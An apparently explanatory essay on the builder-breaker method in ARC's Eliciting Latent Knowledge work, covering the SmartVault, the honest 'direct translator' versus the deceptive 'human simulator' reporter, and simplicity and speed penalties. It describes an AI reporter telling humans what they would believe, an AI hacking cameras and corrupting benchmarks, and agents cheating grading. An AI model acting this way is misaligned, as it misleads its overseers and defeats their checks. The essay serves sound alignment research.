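# Simplicity and speed as tests of which misaligned models count in builder-breaker arguments

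## The builder-breaker game and the two reporters

A builder-breaker argument tests a method for training AI systems before anyone runs it. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a case in which it would produce a misaligned model, meaning one that behaves in a way its developers did not want. The breaker can imagine a model with almost any bad behaviour, so the players need a rule for which models count. One candidate rule counts a bad model only if it is at least as simple as the good one, or at least as fast to run.

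Much of the vocabulary comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) apply the game to the single problem of how to train an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the humans asking cannot check the answer. This problem is known as ELK.

### The SmartVault

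The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. One part of that system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A planner then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast footage looks good, using a model that has learned to imitate human judgements of such footage.

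The humans do not have to follow the actions, which may be far too complicated for them. They judge only what appears on the screen, so a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a picture in front of the lens, can score as well as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. They argue that a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera at once, and that an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position.

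The example also gives some reason for hope, because the information humans need exists inside the predictor, even though they lack a way to get at it. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a screen is hanging in front of the camera, then the screen must be represented somewhere in the predictor's internal computation.

### Two reporters

ARC's report proposes adding a reporter, a part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the humans could reject any plan that loses the diamond, even if they don't understand how the theft works. Cotra wrote in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report that humans can understand that the diamond has left the room, even though they may not be able to understand the technique used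 to steal it.

An obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and to collect questions they can answer confidently. The training examples may include tampering if it is clumsy enough for people to notice. The developers then hope that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

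Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and gives that as its answer.

If a robber takes the diamond and leaves, the forecast footage shows an empty pedestal. The predictor represents the diamond as being in the robber's bag, so the direct translator answers that it is no longer on the pedestal. The human simulator answers as a person who saw the footage would, so it also says the diamond is gone, as does the human who labels the example. If there is no robbery, all three agree that the diamond is safe. They also agree if the robber tapes a photograph crookedly over the lens, because a person can see that something is wrong with the picture.

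Suppose the robber puts up a screen with a flawless image of the diamond and then steals the diamond. The predictor represents both the screen and the theft, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator again starts from the footage, which shows a diamond, and answers that the diamond is there. Human labellers can't correct this answer, because they would look at the same footage and make the same mistake. The developers therefore leave such cases out of the training set, and the two reporters agree on the cases that remain.

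The two therefore have the same training loss, a measure of how badly a model's answers match the labels, which training reduces. Mistakes by the labellers would give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, because only the simulator copies them. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume such mistakes away, because they see several plausible ways to make them rare and think it is hard enough to get the direct translator reliably even from perfect labels.

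Christiano had already described much the same pair as the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy" in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The later names have remained in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses them to motivate a method for training language models on imperfect feedback.

### Bayes nets as a stand-in

To argue about which reporter training would find, the players need some picture of what happens inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues assume that it reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities for the variable at the arrow's head depend on the one at its tail. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Multiplying each variable's probability given its parents yields the probability of a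 complete state of the world:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

The predictor fixes the variables it is given, the early footage and the action sequence, then computes the probabilities of everything else, including the later footage. This step, called inference, can take a great deal of computation. Generating a random world from the net is easy, because one can start at the top and follow the arrows. Working back from an observation to its likely causes can require listing every possible world if one uses the crudest method.

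The humans in the example also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's inference on them.

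An example with invented numbers shows why that inference goes wrong on the hidden theft. Suppose a person expects 990 nights in 1,000 to be quiet, nine to have an open theft and one to have a theft hidden behind a screen. Footage of the diamond rules out an open theft, so the person puts the probability of a hidden theft at 1 in 991 and reasonably concludes that the diamond is safe. The person has also seen the action sequence but cannot tell from it that a screen will go up, whereas in the predictor's net the same actions make the screen almost certain.

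Christiano's earlier post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* puts the human side in a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s took place. P gives the person's probabilities for the courses of events that fit the observation, and Answer turns those probabilities into a reply. The human simulator computes this expression with the predicted footage as part of ω. The direct translator also produces its reply from probabilities over human variables, but it gets them from the predictor's net.

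Christiano and colleagues concede that a real predictor would be a messy mix of rules of thumb, several kinds of model and algorithms nobody has thought of, rather than a tidy Bayes net. They use the Bayes net anyway because it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a strategy meant to work whatever the predictor learns has to work there too. They also expect real predictors to do something like Bayes net inference, among other things, and they report that similar counterexamples defeated the same strategies in the other simple cases they tried.

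In *My research methodology*, an essay that sets out the game, Christiano doubts that the messiness of real models would help. He thinks a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. This is a judgement about models in general, and he doesn't demonstrate it. Still, the builder doesn't have to accept the simplification, and may point to a feature of real learning that the Bayes net omits and demand a test case that includes it.

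### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps. With the SmartVault they go as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The breaker specifies it only as far as it matters, so the Bayes nets go in and the name of the president stays out.
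3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that world, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder may dispute the scenario, by asking for more detail, by looking for a contradiction, or by arguing that the strategy would find the good reporter after all.

The breaker has to come up with another test case if the builder's objection succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails. In the round above, the builder has no objection to offer at step 5. Nobody can say which of the two reporters would result from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a network little by little to lower its loss. Christiano and colleagues treat that uncertainty as enough to reject the strategy.

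The fifth step can matter, as an example in *My research methodology* shows. *My research methodology* describes a failure story in which an AI system predicts everything by simulating the world in terms of atoms. The story does not hold up on inspection, because the computer running the simulation would itself have to be part of the simulated world. Christiano then revised the story so that the system simulates only some things at a low level and treats the rest more roughly. The revised story held up, so the original difficulty returned.

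### Why look for the worst case

Under these rules, a single coherent story of failure defeats a strategy, however unlikely the story is. A strategy that loses the game might therefore still work on every network anyone ever trains. The rule is this strict because Christiano and colleagues worry that a method could work on AI systems of roughly human ability and stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with no clear warning and too little time to find a replacement. A method that works no matter what the network has learned would avoid that risk.

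The game also has a practical advantage, since players can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They can also work on toy cases, because a worst-case method must handle those too. Christiano compares this to algorithm design, where a theorist may ask how a procedure copes with a network made of two dense clusters and two links between them. He also compares it to the early days of cryptography, when people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn part of a secret and only later arrived at exact definitions. He acknowledges that a theorist can write out the whole network but not a whole world, so what makes a failure story plausible remains partly a matter of taste. He was also unsure whether a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all, and in the 2021 report he gave it perhaps a 50 percent chance.

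The worst-case standard applies most naturally to the test case, because the developers do not choose what the predictor learns. It is harder to apply to the bad reporter, because training does not search for the most harmful reporter that fits the data, and such a reporter can exist without being a likely product of training. Christiano and colleagues rule out some reporters that fit the data. For example, they exclude one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". It could fit data from earlier years perfectly, but they expect any realistic form of regularization to get rid of it.

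### Simplicity, speed and the tie between the reporters

Regularization is one of a handful of terms that the rest of the argument needs. The description length of a model is the number of bits it takes to write the model down in some fixed language, and its running time is the number of computation steps it takes to answer. The two can pull apart. A program that multiplies by repeated addition is short but slow, while a printed table of products is long and quick to consult. (How to choose the language and count the steps is a problem in itself.)

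Inductive bias is anything, other than agreement with the training examples, that makes a learner generalize from them in one way rather than another. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980. A network can have an inductive bias that nobody designed. A regularizer, or penalty, is a term that developers deliberately add to the training loss, and it increases with some property of the model, such as its size or running time.

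total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Such a penalty usually trades some accuracy on the training data for a model with less of the penalised property. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reserves the word "regularization" for that trade, and "inductive bias" for a preference that breaks ties among models that fit the data perfectly. In the ELK case, the penalty breaks a tie. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, so for any positive λ the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss.

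Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They prove that if a training strategy has no tie-break among the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Their proof assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so this can happen even when nothing needs to be translated between them.

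The theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between reporters with the same answers. A penalty on size or running time can make training favour one such reporter over another, though not necessarily the honest one. Behaviour in training cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so the question is whether we may use an argument from simplicity or speed to do so.

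## What the breaker has to state, and when two models tie

An argument from simplicity or speed compares two models in one hypothetical world. The breaker should state the test case, the best good model in it, the bad model, and the training loss and penalty of each model, because a judge can't check the argument without them. In the SmartVault example, the test case consists of the two Bayes nets, the good model is the direct translator, and the bad model is the human simulator.

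Let L be the question-answering loss, R the penalty and λ its weight. (Defining R takes some care, but any fixed definition will do for now.) A bad model b is admissible if, in some possible world,

L(b) + λR(b) ≤ L(g) + λR(g)

where g is the best good model in that world, meaning the good model with the lowest total.

A tie counts in the breaker's favour, because a strategy that leaves the choice between g and b to chance gives no reason to expect g. The breaker doesn't have to show that training would produce b itself. A third model might have a lower total than both, but it could not be good, since g has the lowest total of all the good models.

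The condition assumes that training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. Christiano and colleagues make the same assumption when they say that, with error-free data, training will find whichever reporter has the lower penalty. Real training may not behave like this, but that is a separate question from which model has the lower total loss.

The breaker's bad model has to be compared with the best good model. Otherwise, the breaker could win by describing a clumsy good model. For example, a direct translator that looks up every point in space twice is slower than it needs to be, so beating it proves little. Christiano and colleagues often let the builder revise the good reporter after seeing the bad one, for example by borrowing ideas from it. If the human simulator saves time with a shortcut that the direct translator could also use, the judge should compare the simulator with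 a direct translator that uses the shortcut.

### Choosing the world and ranking the models

The builder first fixes the training strategy, including R and λ. The breaker then looks for the worst case over worlds and may pick a very unlikely one, but has to accept how the penalty ranks models in that world.

Suppose λ is 1 and both reporters answer every training question correctly. In a world with a small predictor, the direct translator has a penalty of 20 and the human simulator a penalty of 50. In a world with a much larger predictor, the translator's penalty is 80 and the simulator's is still 50. The breaker may choose the second world, where the simulator is admissible, and the builder can't object that most predictors are small. But the breaker can't use a bad reporter with a penalty of 90 in that world, however harmful it would be.

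All the numbers also have to come from the same world. One of ARC's counterexamples needs a single predictor that has both a short description and a huge number of variables. Christiano and colleagues offer a model of physics in which a great many atoms obey the same few laws.

### Why "banana" fails and the human simulator does not

The condition excludes the "banana" reporter, which answers correctly except in 2022. Christiano and colleagues dismiss this reporter in a footnote without working through the comparison. The "banana" reporter is a direct translator with an exception added. Suppose the exception takes 40 bits to write down and all the training data come from before 2022. The direct translator and the "banana" reporter then have the same loss, but the "banana" reporter's description is 40 bits longer, so its total is higher by 40λ.

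Choosing another world doesn't help the breaker. A larger predictor may require a longer translator, but the "banana" reporter contains that translator, so it grows too. In every world, deleting the exception leaves a good reporter that is 40 bits shorter and gives the same answers in training. If the data did include questions from 2022, the exception would also raise the loss. The good reporter also does better under a penalty on running time if the penalty counts the steps taken on training questions, because the "banana" reporter has to check the date on each of them and never saves work by saying "banana".

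The same reasoning excludes some less silly reporters. One such reporter translates honestly unless the tampering would fool a person, in which case it simulates the person. It contains a complete direct translator, a human simulator and a switch between them, so deleting everything but the translator again leaves a shorter reporter with the same training loss.

The human simulator counts as a counterexample because it contains no direct translator, so deleting parts of it can't leave a shorter honest reporter. It needs a model of how people reason, a procedure for running that model, and a way to read the footage out of the predictor. Its size depends mainly on the human's Bayes net, while the translator's size depends on how the predictor represents things, so which one is shorter can vary between worlds. The breaker can therefore look for a world in which the simulator is shorter.

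### How plausible the world has to be

Much now depends on which worlds count as possible. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is basically plausible until someone shows it isn't, and he called this "a pretty low bar".

The builder can ask the breaker for details. Christiano and colleagues seldom make a strategy or a counterexample fully precise, but they think it should always be possible to make it more precise. They compare a vague counterexample to an informal proof that a mathematician expects to be able to formalise. If the breaker tries to add the details and fails, the counterexample was not a good one.

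A builder might ask the breaker for more detail, and each addition gives the builder another chance to find a contradiction. *My research methodology* gives an example in which an AI system hacks the cameras so that people approve of its plan. The breaker could add that the system opens a security hole by changing some configuration files, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The breaker could also explain how the system benefits from the hack. Perhaps the developers were training it to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance.

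The breaker usually starts by attacking a whole family of strategies, such as every penalty on complexity. If no single counterexample defeats the whole family, the builder also has to give details by saying which strategy in it to use, and a specific strategy is easier to attack. A judge should check that a counterexample to a family covers every member, since the builder may otherwise switch to one it misses.

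The builder may also rely on an assumption about the real world, which Christiano wants the players to state. They can then discard any story that violates it. He also discards stories in which the model fails only because it is too weak, since he doesn't think alignment methods have to work for models that can't use language or roughly understand what people want.

A reader of the essay proposed a scale of five standards for accepting an alignment scheme:

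- **Naive:** there is a story about how the scheme works.
- **Typical case:** after a hard search for ways the scheme could fail, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
- **Worst case:** after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible way for it to fail.
- **Ordinary paranoia:** nobody can think of a logically and physically possible way for it to fail.
- **Security mindset:** there is also a written argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

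The reader placed Christiano at "worst case" but said this depends on what "plausible" means, since a loose meaning turns the standard into ordinary paranoia and a strict one turns it into the typical case. Christiano answered that he saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia. He saw no need for a firm line as long as the most plausible remaining failure becomes less plausible over time. He regarded the security mindset as a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to increasingly replace this kind of theory on the way there.

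This reply makes plausibility a matter of degree, so a judge should record both who won and how strange a world the breaker needed. A penalty that fails only in a very strange world is better than one that fails in an ordinary world, even though the breaker wins in both cases.

### Does the low bar let in everything?

A breaker can seem to defeat any strategy by saying that the developers overlooked some circumstance, that the model learned a rule that works in all the circumstances they considered, and that disaster follows when the overlooked one arises. No builder can rule this out, because no one can think of every circumstance.

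This story doesn't describe a model. A judge can ask what rule the model learned, where the rule breaks down, and why the result is a disaster rather than just a useless answer. Once the breaker answers, the builder can look for a good model that fits the data at least as well and has a lower penalty. The "banana" story does specify the rule and the circumstance, but it fails because of its penalty.

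The judge still has some discretion. A judge can't ask about a billion parameters one at a time, so at some point they have to accept that the breaker could fill in the rest, and two careful judges might stop asking at different points.

### What makes an answer unambiguously bad

A reporter with a low enough total helps the breaker only if it is actually bad. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions that the bad answer must meet.

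The model must understand the question. It does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" can't have misunderstood a question about whether the diamond is still in the room.

The answer must also be clearly wrong, which usually means a typical case and a question about something concrete. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly stolen it. The right answer is much less clear if someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, so the breaker shouldn't build a counterexample on that case.

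Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. For example, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake will be on the pedestal, but the reporter answers that the real diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgement. The lack of a definition matters less because the human simulator easily meets all three requirements. They also discuss cases they would not accept as counterexamples. Suppose people believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, while the AI's model of the world contains viruses. A question about miasma may have no clear right answer, so a strange reply to it wouldn't defeat a strategy.

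### Better data and stronger simulators

So far the two reporters have had the same training loss. A builder might try to break the tie with better data, so that the choice doesn't depend on the penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do this. Each raises the loss of one bad reporter but leaves another with the same loss as the direct translator.

One option is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

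The breaker responds with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net. This improved simulator behaves like an observer who checks all 100 flaws, so it notices number 9. It still misses tampering that the predictor fails to recognise, but so does the direct translator, so the two tie again. Outside training, however, the AI may use an attack that appears nowhere in the human's net, such as one that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory through harmless-looking operations. Only the direct translator reports that attack.

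If the gap lies in what people understand, the builder can try to close it with AI assistants that help people do science. Christiano and colleagues grant that these assistants are honest and work as well as the builder could hope. People then learn about the transistors, and the operator can use the new knowledge in training examples. A simulator that relies on the old human net gets those examples wrong.

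This time the breaker's reply depends on the requirement that a strategy be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the AI without it. Gradient descent might find a good predictive model with much less computation than any process that leaves people understanding the result. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take far less computation than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The new bad reporter does its best inference in the most advanced human-understandable net that the available computation allows.

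A builder could answer that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a valid move, but they don't see how the builder could establish it. The breaker could answer "no" each time the builder asked whether some experiment would teach people the missing fact, and it is hard to see where a contradiction would appear. The counterexample stands largely because the burden of proof is on the builder.

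Imitative generalization gives people the model that gradient descent would have found. It searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that lets people make the best predictions with AI help, while also considering how likely people think the change is. A person who has adopted the new net then operates the vault and labels the results.

However, the best net for prediction may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. Or its variables might have the familiar names but refer to different things, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then predict the footage but couldn't use the net to tell what had happened to the diamond. They would have to work out how its variables correspond to ordinary objects, which is the problem they started with. Christiano and colleagues think the right correspondence might be obvious once someone finds it, but they want a general account of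 how people would recognise it.

Better data therefore changes which bad reporter's penalty the breaker has to state, and this can affect the result. Suppose λ is 1 and a plain human simulator has a penalty of 50. After the builder adds the operator's labels, the plain simulator makes 12 mistakes in training, for a total of 62. An improved simulator makes no mistakes but has a penalty of 58. If the direct translator's penalty is 60, the improved simulator is admissible and the plain one isn't. If the translator's penalty is 55, neither is admissible, although the plain simulator would have beaten the translator on the original data, where its total was 50. The breaker can't combine the improved simulator's perfect score with the plain simulator's penalty.

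The reason for the extra penalty varies by reporter. Checking every flaw an operator might have used takes more time, while the enlarged net that follows AI-assisted science may take more bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues call all these reporters "human simulators", so a judge has to ask which version a claim is about.

### How many labelling errors a penalty can survive

The tie also breaks if the labels contain mistakes. Only the human simulator copies them, so it fits the labels better regardless of its size or speed.

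Suppose each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, and the weighted penalty favours the direct translator by 5, with, say, 20 for the translator and 25 for the simulator.

| Labelling errors | Direct translator's total | Human simulator's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | translator wins |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | translator wins |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | tie, so the simulator is admissible |
| 6 | 26 | 25 | simulator wins |

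The translator wins only while the number of errors is less than λ(R(b) − R(g)), which is 5 here. Only errors that a simulator could predict count, such as being fooled by a convincing picture. A random clerical error that neither reporter can predict penalizes both equally.

The builder could raise λ to make the margin larger, but a large enough λ also makes a useless reporter admissible. For example, a reporter that answers "yes" to every question has almost no penalty. Even if it gets 1,000 training questions wrong, it beats the direct translator once the translator's weighted penalty is more than about 1,000 units higher.

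Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem before ARC's report, put more weight on data errors. According to Christiano and colleagues, he was tentatively optimistic about handling the problem in the AI systems of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful ones, because the best way to predict the labels will always involve modelling the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues think inductive bias is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle, and note that a method which favours the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors. They see the disagreement as being about which part of the problem to work on first.

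In the inequality, Yudkowsky is concerned with L and ARC with R. Either can decide the outcome, and their relative importance depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose labellers make one predictable mistake per million questions and the loss adds up over all the questions. The translator in the table wins with four million questions, which contain about four errors, but loses with six million, which contain about six, even though the labellers and the penalty are the same. At a constant error rate, a large enough training set outweighs any fixed penalty advantage, which is a point in favour of Yudkowsky's emphasis.

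Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the number of errors. The loss can penalise a reporter only when its answer is unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that an honest answer isn't penalised just because a labeller would have worded it differently. AI critics can point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and the labeller can then decline to judge. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, and if 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. The developers can also look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, and recheck or discard them.

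These suggestions are plausible, but they can't be judged without considering the penalty. A margin of five errors might be comfortable for a training set of 10,000 questions, whereas with a billion questions it requires an error rate below five in a billion.

### AI models as breakers

AI models can now play the breaker too, so a judge needs to know how often their counterexamples are valid. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) studies a closely related game about definitions of ordinary concepts such as "friend" and "game". One instance of a model gives a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats.

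Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, rated 60 counterexamples by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32 percent, while the same model, acting as judge, accepted 60 percent. A human rater and the model disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the human rejected a counterexample that the model accepted. Any two human raters gave the same verdict on between 57 and 78 percent of the items.

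Later attacks were weaker. Opus 4.5 accepted 69 percent of the counterexamples to the original definitions, but only 17 to 30 percent of those from the sixth round onwards. Newer models have replaced it and may do better. Still, a judge shouldn't let a model rate its own counterexamples unless people check a sample, and shouldn't treat a long list of objections as evidence that a strategy is flawed.

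Alignment counterexamples have one advantage over counterexamples to definitions, because part of the verdict can be calculated. Christiano and colleagues wrote one of theirs as pseudocode for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A judge could similarly ask an AI breaker for working code for a small world, a good reporter and a bad reporter, so that a separate program can measure the losses and penalties.

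The breaker may learn to exploit an automatic score. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents can already do practical research on problems whose outcomes can be graded. Its test problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The agents also found unanticipated ways to cheat the grading. An AI breaker might likewise exploit a bug in the code that measures running time, or submit a direct translator that is slower than necessary. The builder should therefore have a chance to improve the good reporter before the score counts, and people should decide whether the bad reporter's answers are unambiguously bad.

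An AI breaker's failure to find a counterexample is harder to interpret. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that automating alignment research could lead to catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if the AI agents don't deliberately sabotage it. Before counting a failed search in a strategy's favour, a judge should test the breaker on strategies with known flaws. The details of those strategies should be new, because a model that has read ARC's report could repeat its counterexamples without being able to find others.

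## Choosing a measure of simplicity and speed

The admissibility condition takes the penalty R as given. To calculate R, the builder has to decide what makes one model simpler or faster than another, and a different decision can reverse the ranking of the same two reporters.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard theoretical measure of simplicity dates from the 1960s. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, defines the complexity of an object y relative to an object x as the length of the shortest program that produces y from x:

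K(y | x) = the smallest length of any program p that outputs y when given x

With no x to start from, this becomes the plain complexity K(y). For a reporter, the natural version is the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers as the reporter.

The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, for any two suitable general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every y,

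|K₁(y) − K₂(y)| ≤ C

The proof puts an interpreter for the second language in front of a program written in that language, so that the program runs in the first. The interpreter is the same length for every program, so it adds only a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

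That is little comfort to a judge, who has two particular reporters and a fixed gap between them. A change of language can lengthen one reporter by C and shorten the other by C, so it can reduce the gap by as much as 2C. If C is 200 bits, a lead of 300 bits might reverse in another language, whereas a lead of 10,000 bits could not. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices would give answers that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. (A breaker who can widen the gap without limit by choosing a larger predictor can ignore the constant altogether.)

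The guess depends on what "reasonable" means. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to add a very short command to an existing language that stands for one chosen long program. A builder would want such a command for the direct translator, but anyone who could write it into the language would already have the translator and wouldn't need to train one. The breaker can't add a command for the human simulator either, because the builder chooses the language.

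Kolmogorov also points out that no general procedure can calculate K. Writing a program shows that K is at most that program's length, but a shorter one may exist. This is harder on the breaker, who can show that a human simulator is short by writing one but can't show that the best direct translator is long by writing a long one.

### Charging for time

Kolmogorov's definition of complexity ignores how much work a program has to do, which he named as a disadvantage. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) repeats an example from the computer scientist Leonard Adleman. "The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is a short description of a number, but finding the number from it takes a great deal of computation. Kolmogorov suggested studying the length of the shortest program that finishes within t steps. A builder could similarly limit the reporter's running time,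 which Christiano and colleagues mention as an alternative to a penalty.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, published in 1984, added the logarithm of the running time to the length. In bits, his measure is

Kt(y | x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ t)

where p produces y from x in t steps. Doubling the running time therefore costs the same as one more bit of program.

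The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. Suppose a computer runs all possible programs side by side, and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit in its length. A program of length l gets about one step in every 2ˡ, so if it needs t steps, it finishes after about 2ˡ × t steps in total. The logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. Levin had already stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that problems whose solutions are quick to check have a search algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term. Trying candidates in order of increasing Kt gives such an algorithm.

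Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, turns a similar idea into probabilities. A coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and if that takes i tosses, the starting allowance is 2ⁱ steps. Further tosses choose the bits of a program, and each bit halves the allowance. A program of l bits that needs t steps is chosen and finishes with probability roughly 2⁻²ˡ/t, because the coin has to produce the right l bits and also a starting allowance of about 2ˡ × t. One more bit of program therefore lowers the probability as much as two doublings of the running time.

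Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a variant of this prior can predict sequences from any probability distribution that a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Their result is about predicting data, so it gives no reason to think that, of two reporters that give the same answers in training, the faster one is honest.

A builder might prefer to penalize time alone. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), a review of proposals to use speed against deceptive models, notes that step counts don't yield a proper probability distribution without a simplicity term. Infinitely many machines can halt equally fast, for example because they differ only in instructions they never use, and they can't all have the same positive probability. A penalty doesn't have to be a probability distribution, but penalizing only time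 also lets the breaker propose a reporter that stores the answer to every training question in an enormous table. This reporter fits the training data perfectly and answers almost instantly, but it can give any answer to questions outside training. Penalizing length or limiting the reporter's size would rule it out.

### One pair of reporters under five penalties

Suppose that in some world the direct translator takes 60,000 bits to describe and a million steps to answer a question, while the human simulator takes only 6,329 bits but a billion steps. Both answer every training question correctly.

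| Penalty | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 60,000 | 6,329 | simulator |
| Time in steps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | translator |
| Kt | 60,020 | 6,359 | simulator |
| Length plus 0.00001 bits per step | 60,010 | 16,329 | simulator |
| Length plus 0.0001 bits per step | 60,100 | 106,329 | translator |

Kt hardly differs from length here. The translator is a thousand times faster, but Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, so this speed offsets about 10 bits of the 53,671-bit gap in length. The simulator would lose under Kt only if it ran more than 2⁵³⁶⁷¹ times as long as the translator, which no computer could do. A judge should therefore treat an argument from Kt as an argument from simplicity, unless the two reporters have nearly the same length.

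A linear penalty on steps can give either result, depending on the rate. The two totals are equal at 53,671 ÷ 999,000,000, or about 0.000054 bits per step, and the translator has the lower total at any higher rate. The theory doesn't single out a rate, and a rate has no meaning until the builder defines a step. If a hundred of these steps count as one, the threshold rises to 0.0054. The same change lowers both Kt values by about 6.6 bits, so their difference stays the same.

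The table also assumes that each reporter comes in one version. Suppose the builder finds a compressed translator of 40,000 bits that needs ten billion steps. It is the best good model under a length penalty alone, but at 0.0001 bits per step its total is 1,040,000 bits, and the original translator is far better. The judge has to find the best good model again whenever R changes, and must use the length and running time of the same program.

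The physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett ran into a related problem when he tried to define how much computation lies behind an object. Semenov and colleagues recount that he considered using the running time of the shortest program that produces the object. But when a much faster program is only a few bits longer, slightly changing the object or translating the programs for another machine can switch which program is shortest, and the running time can then change sharply. Bennett's more robust version uses the running time of the fastest program within a stated number of bits of the shortest. A judge could likewise check whether allowing a slightly longer translator would admit a much faster one.

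### Parameter norms and clock time

ARC's pseudocode uses quantities that are easier to compute. The complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters (the squared L2 norm). The speed penalty is the elapsed time between the question and the answer.

The norm measures how large the parameters are, not how many bits it takes to write them down. A million weights that are each 0.001 or −0.001 have a squared norm of 1, but if their signs follow no pattern, recording the signs takes a million bits. A single weight of 2 has a squared norm of 4 and takes only a few bits. Networks that compute the same thing can also have different norms. Two weights of 1 in a row multiply a signal by 1, and so do weights of 10 and 0.1, but the squared norms are 2 and 100.01.

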